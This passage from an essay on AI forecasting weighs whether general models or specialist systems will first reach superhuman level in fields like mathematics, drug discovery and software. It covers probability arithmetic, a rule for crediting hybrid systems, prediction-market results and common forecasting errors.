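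General models' yearly chances of reaching superhuman level are probably rising in many fields. Suppose g starts at 0.02 and doubles every year, while s stays at 0.1. The general model then has about a 65% chance of getting there first, compared with 17% if g stayed constant. The yearly chances can also rise suddenly. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* gives the example of adding large numbers, where models improved sharply once people prompted them to work step by step.

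Specialists' chances may rise too, partly because of general models. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) suggests using a general model to generate training data for a narrow one. Computing is also getting cheaper. Genewein and colleagues expect the computing cost of a fixed AI workload to fall at least fourfold a year. At a fourfold rate, a $5 million search for a proof would cost about $1,200 after six years, which a small company could easily afford.

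### Being first across many fields

One general model can reach superhuman level in several fields at once. If a new training method makes it much better at reasoning, it might surpass the best experts in three fields on the day of its release. If three specialist systems each have an independent 10% chance of surpassing the experts in their own field in a given year, the chance that all three succeed that year is one in a thousand.

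The next table uses three fields where g and s are both 0.1. In the middle column, the general model's successes in the three fields are independent. In the last column, it either crosses all three marks or none.

| Question | General model crosses marks separately | General model crosses all marks together |
|---|---|---|
| First in any of the three fields | 50% | 25% |
| First in one chosen field | 50% | 50% |
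| First to cover all three fields | 50% | 75% |

If the general model crosses the marks in all three fields at the same time, it is less likely to be the first to cross any mark, because it has one chance at an early success while the specialists have three. But it is more likely to cover all three fields before the specialists do, because their combined coverage isn't complete until the slowest one succeeds. With ten such fields, the general model's chance of covering them all first would be 91%.

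The true figures are probably between the two columns. If half of the general model's chance in each field came from advances that help in all three, it would have a 40% chance of being first in any field and a 61% chance of covering all of them.

Robin Hanson argues in *How Lumpy AI Services?* that a single advance rarely helps everywhere at once. Genewein and colleagues expect the first AI with roughly human-level general intelligence to be superhuman at many tasks, because current models already are, but they allow that progress may be uneven across tasks. The OpenAI model that solved Navier–Stokes resolved more than 100 other long-standing problems within weeks, but all of them were in mathematics.

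Specialist systems aren't completely independent either. Their developers rent the same chips and read the same papers, so a better training method could improve all of the systems in the same year.

### A rule for hybrids

How hybrids are classified can change a forecast more than new evidence would. Suppose that, in some field, the yearly chance of reaching superhuman level is 1% for purely general models, 5% for pure specialists, and 4% for hybrids. The chance that general models get there first is then 50% if hybrids count as general, but 10% if they count as specialists.

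Hybrids are likely to be common because both sides can profit from them. *Fine-Tuning Games* (Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari, 2023) models a general developer and a specialist who agree on how to share revenue before either invests. In one example, the general developer brings a product to a performance of 21, the specialist raises it to 25, and they split the revenue 80 to 20. If the best experts scored 24, only the hybrid would beat them. In the model, some specialists instead sell the general product without improving it, and others stay out altogether.

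The rule proposed here has three steps:

1. Name the task.
2. Find the part of the system that performs it.
3. Credit whichever side paid for most of that part's development. If the costs are secret, count the part as general only if it can still do many unrelated kinds of work.

Google's gold medal at the 2025 Mathematical Olympiad counts as a result for general models, even though Gemini had specialist help. According to *Google and OpenAI Get 2025 IMO Gold*, Google gave Gemini a selected collection of good solutions to mathematics problems and hints on how to approach Olympiad problems. Google hasn't said what this extra mathematics work cost. But Gemini wrote the proofs itself, and Google planned to offer a version of the same model to its ordinary subscribers.

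AlphaProof, the previous year's system, is by contrast a specialist. Epoch AI's *What will the IMO tell us about AI math capabilities* notes that AlphaProof contains at least one adapted language model but can only solve mathematics problems.

### What other people have forecast

Published forecasts rarely separate general models from specialists. One exception is a small prediction market, Manifold's *Will the best AI score on the IMO 2025 be more like…*, which asked whether the top system would resemble AlphaProof, a specialist, or o3, a general reasoning model from OpenAI. Traders put the odds of AlphaProof at 93% shortly before the market closed, up from 85% in an earlier snapshot. General models from Google and OpenAI then solved five of the six problems. Epoch AI's *We didn’t learn much from the IMO* (2025) reports that Harmonic's specialist system solved the same five. This tie was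 a weaker result for specialists than the traders' odds implied.

In Haifisch's question on the forecasting site Metaculus, *Will an oracle superintelligence be developed before a general superintelligence?*, 149 forecasters gave a 77% chance that the oracle would come first. This forecast is less relevant to specialist systems than it sounds, because an oracle usually means an AI that only answers questions, and it could answer them in every field.

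Other forecasts cover a field without asking which kind of system will lead:

- In drug discovery, a quarter of the experts surveyed by Murphy and colleagues expected AI-discovered drugs to earn most of the revenue from newly approved US drugs in 2040. Another quarter expected less than 10%.
- In software, Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* asked when AI would succeed at 80% of tasks that take an expert eight hours. The median expert said 2030, the median superforecaster (someone with an excellent forecasting record) said 2028, and the median member of the public said 2037.
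- In mathematics, the median expert in the survey by Murphy and colleagues gave a 60% chance that AI would solve a Millennium Prize Problem, or help substantially, by 2040.

The mathematics question shows how much the wording matters. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *A Professional Superforecaster Walks Us Through His AI Progress Forecasts*, Dan Mayland explains why he gave only a 2% chance by 2027. The Clay Mathematics Institute, which awards the prizes, requires a published solution, a wait of at least two years and general acceptance by mathematicians. For the one problem solved earlier, the institute's announcement came seven years after publication. OpenAI had its Navier–Stokes proof in September 2026, so Mayland could still be right about official recognition by 2027, but his 2% badly misled anyone who took it as a forecast of when AI would find a proof.

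### How such forecasts go wrong

More funding does not necessarily mean more capability. Isomorphic Labs has raised about 500 times the estimated cost of developing WeatherNext 3, yet it has reportedly put no drug into human trials, while WeatherNext 3 is among the best systems in its field. Funding should therefore affect the estimate of g or s only to the extent that it buys something the field lacks.

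A forecaster who chooses the fields after seeing the results can make either general models or specialist systems look unbeatable. Chess, protein structure and weather support specialists, while mathematics and software support general models. Even if a coin toss decided the winner in each of ten fields, there would be an 89% chance that each side won at least three. Forecasters should list the fields before looking at the results, then report all of them.

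Forecasters can also change the baseline without noticing, for example by comparing Olympiad scores from different years. Google's specialists scored 28 in 2024 and general models scored 35 in 2025, but on different problems. The coach of the US team uses a scale that rates each problem's difficulty. AlphaProof solved a problem rated 40 in 2024, while the five problems that general models solved in 2025 were all rated 25 or lower, and the one they missed was rated 50. Epoch AI concluded that it was impossible to tell from the contest whether general models had caught up. The research results of 2026 are much better evidence that they have.

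The threshold for superhuman performance can also change. Klainerman (2026), in *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?*, argues that the creative core of mathematics is discovering and understanding concepts, not just proving theorems. A new forecast could reasonably use that threshold, but it should keep the record of which system reached the earlier one.

Public AI products can lag well behind labs' internal models. *OpenAI Claims IMO Gold Medal* reports that when OpenAI announced its 2025 Olympiad result, it said it would not release a model that good at mathematics for several months. Scientific American's *As AI keeps improving, mathematicians struggle to foretell their own future* describes a later test with ten research problems. The best public models proved two, and outside groups that combined several models managed one more. Google and OpenAI at least partly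 solved eight. Better unreleased models are one possible explanation for the gap. Developers of specialist systems also keep some private, as Isomorphic does with IsoDDE, so the forecast should allow for hidden progress on both sides.

Finally, people can classify hybrids to suit their thesis. Claude's protein binders look like a success for general models if the task is running a design campaign, but for specialists if the task is predicting which proteins will bind. Both descriptions are fair, so the forecaster has to choose the task before seeing the results.
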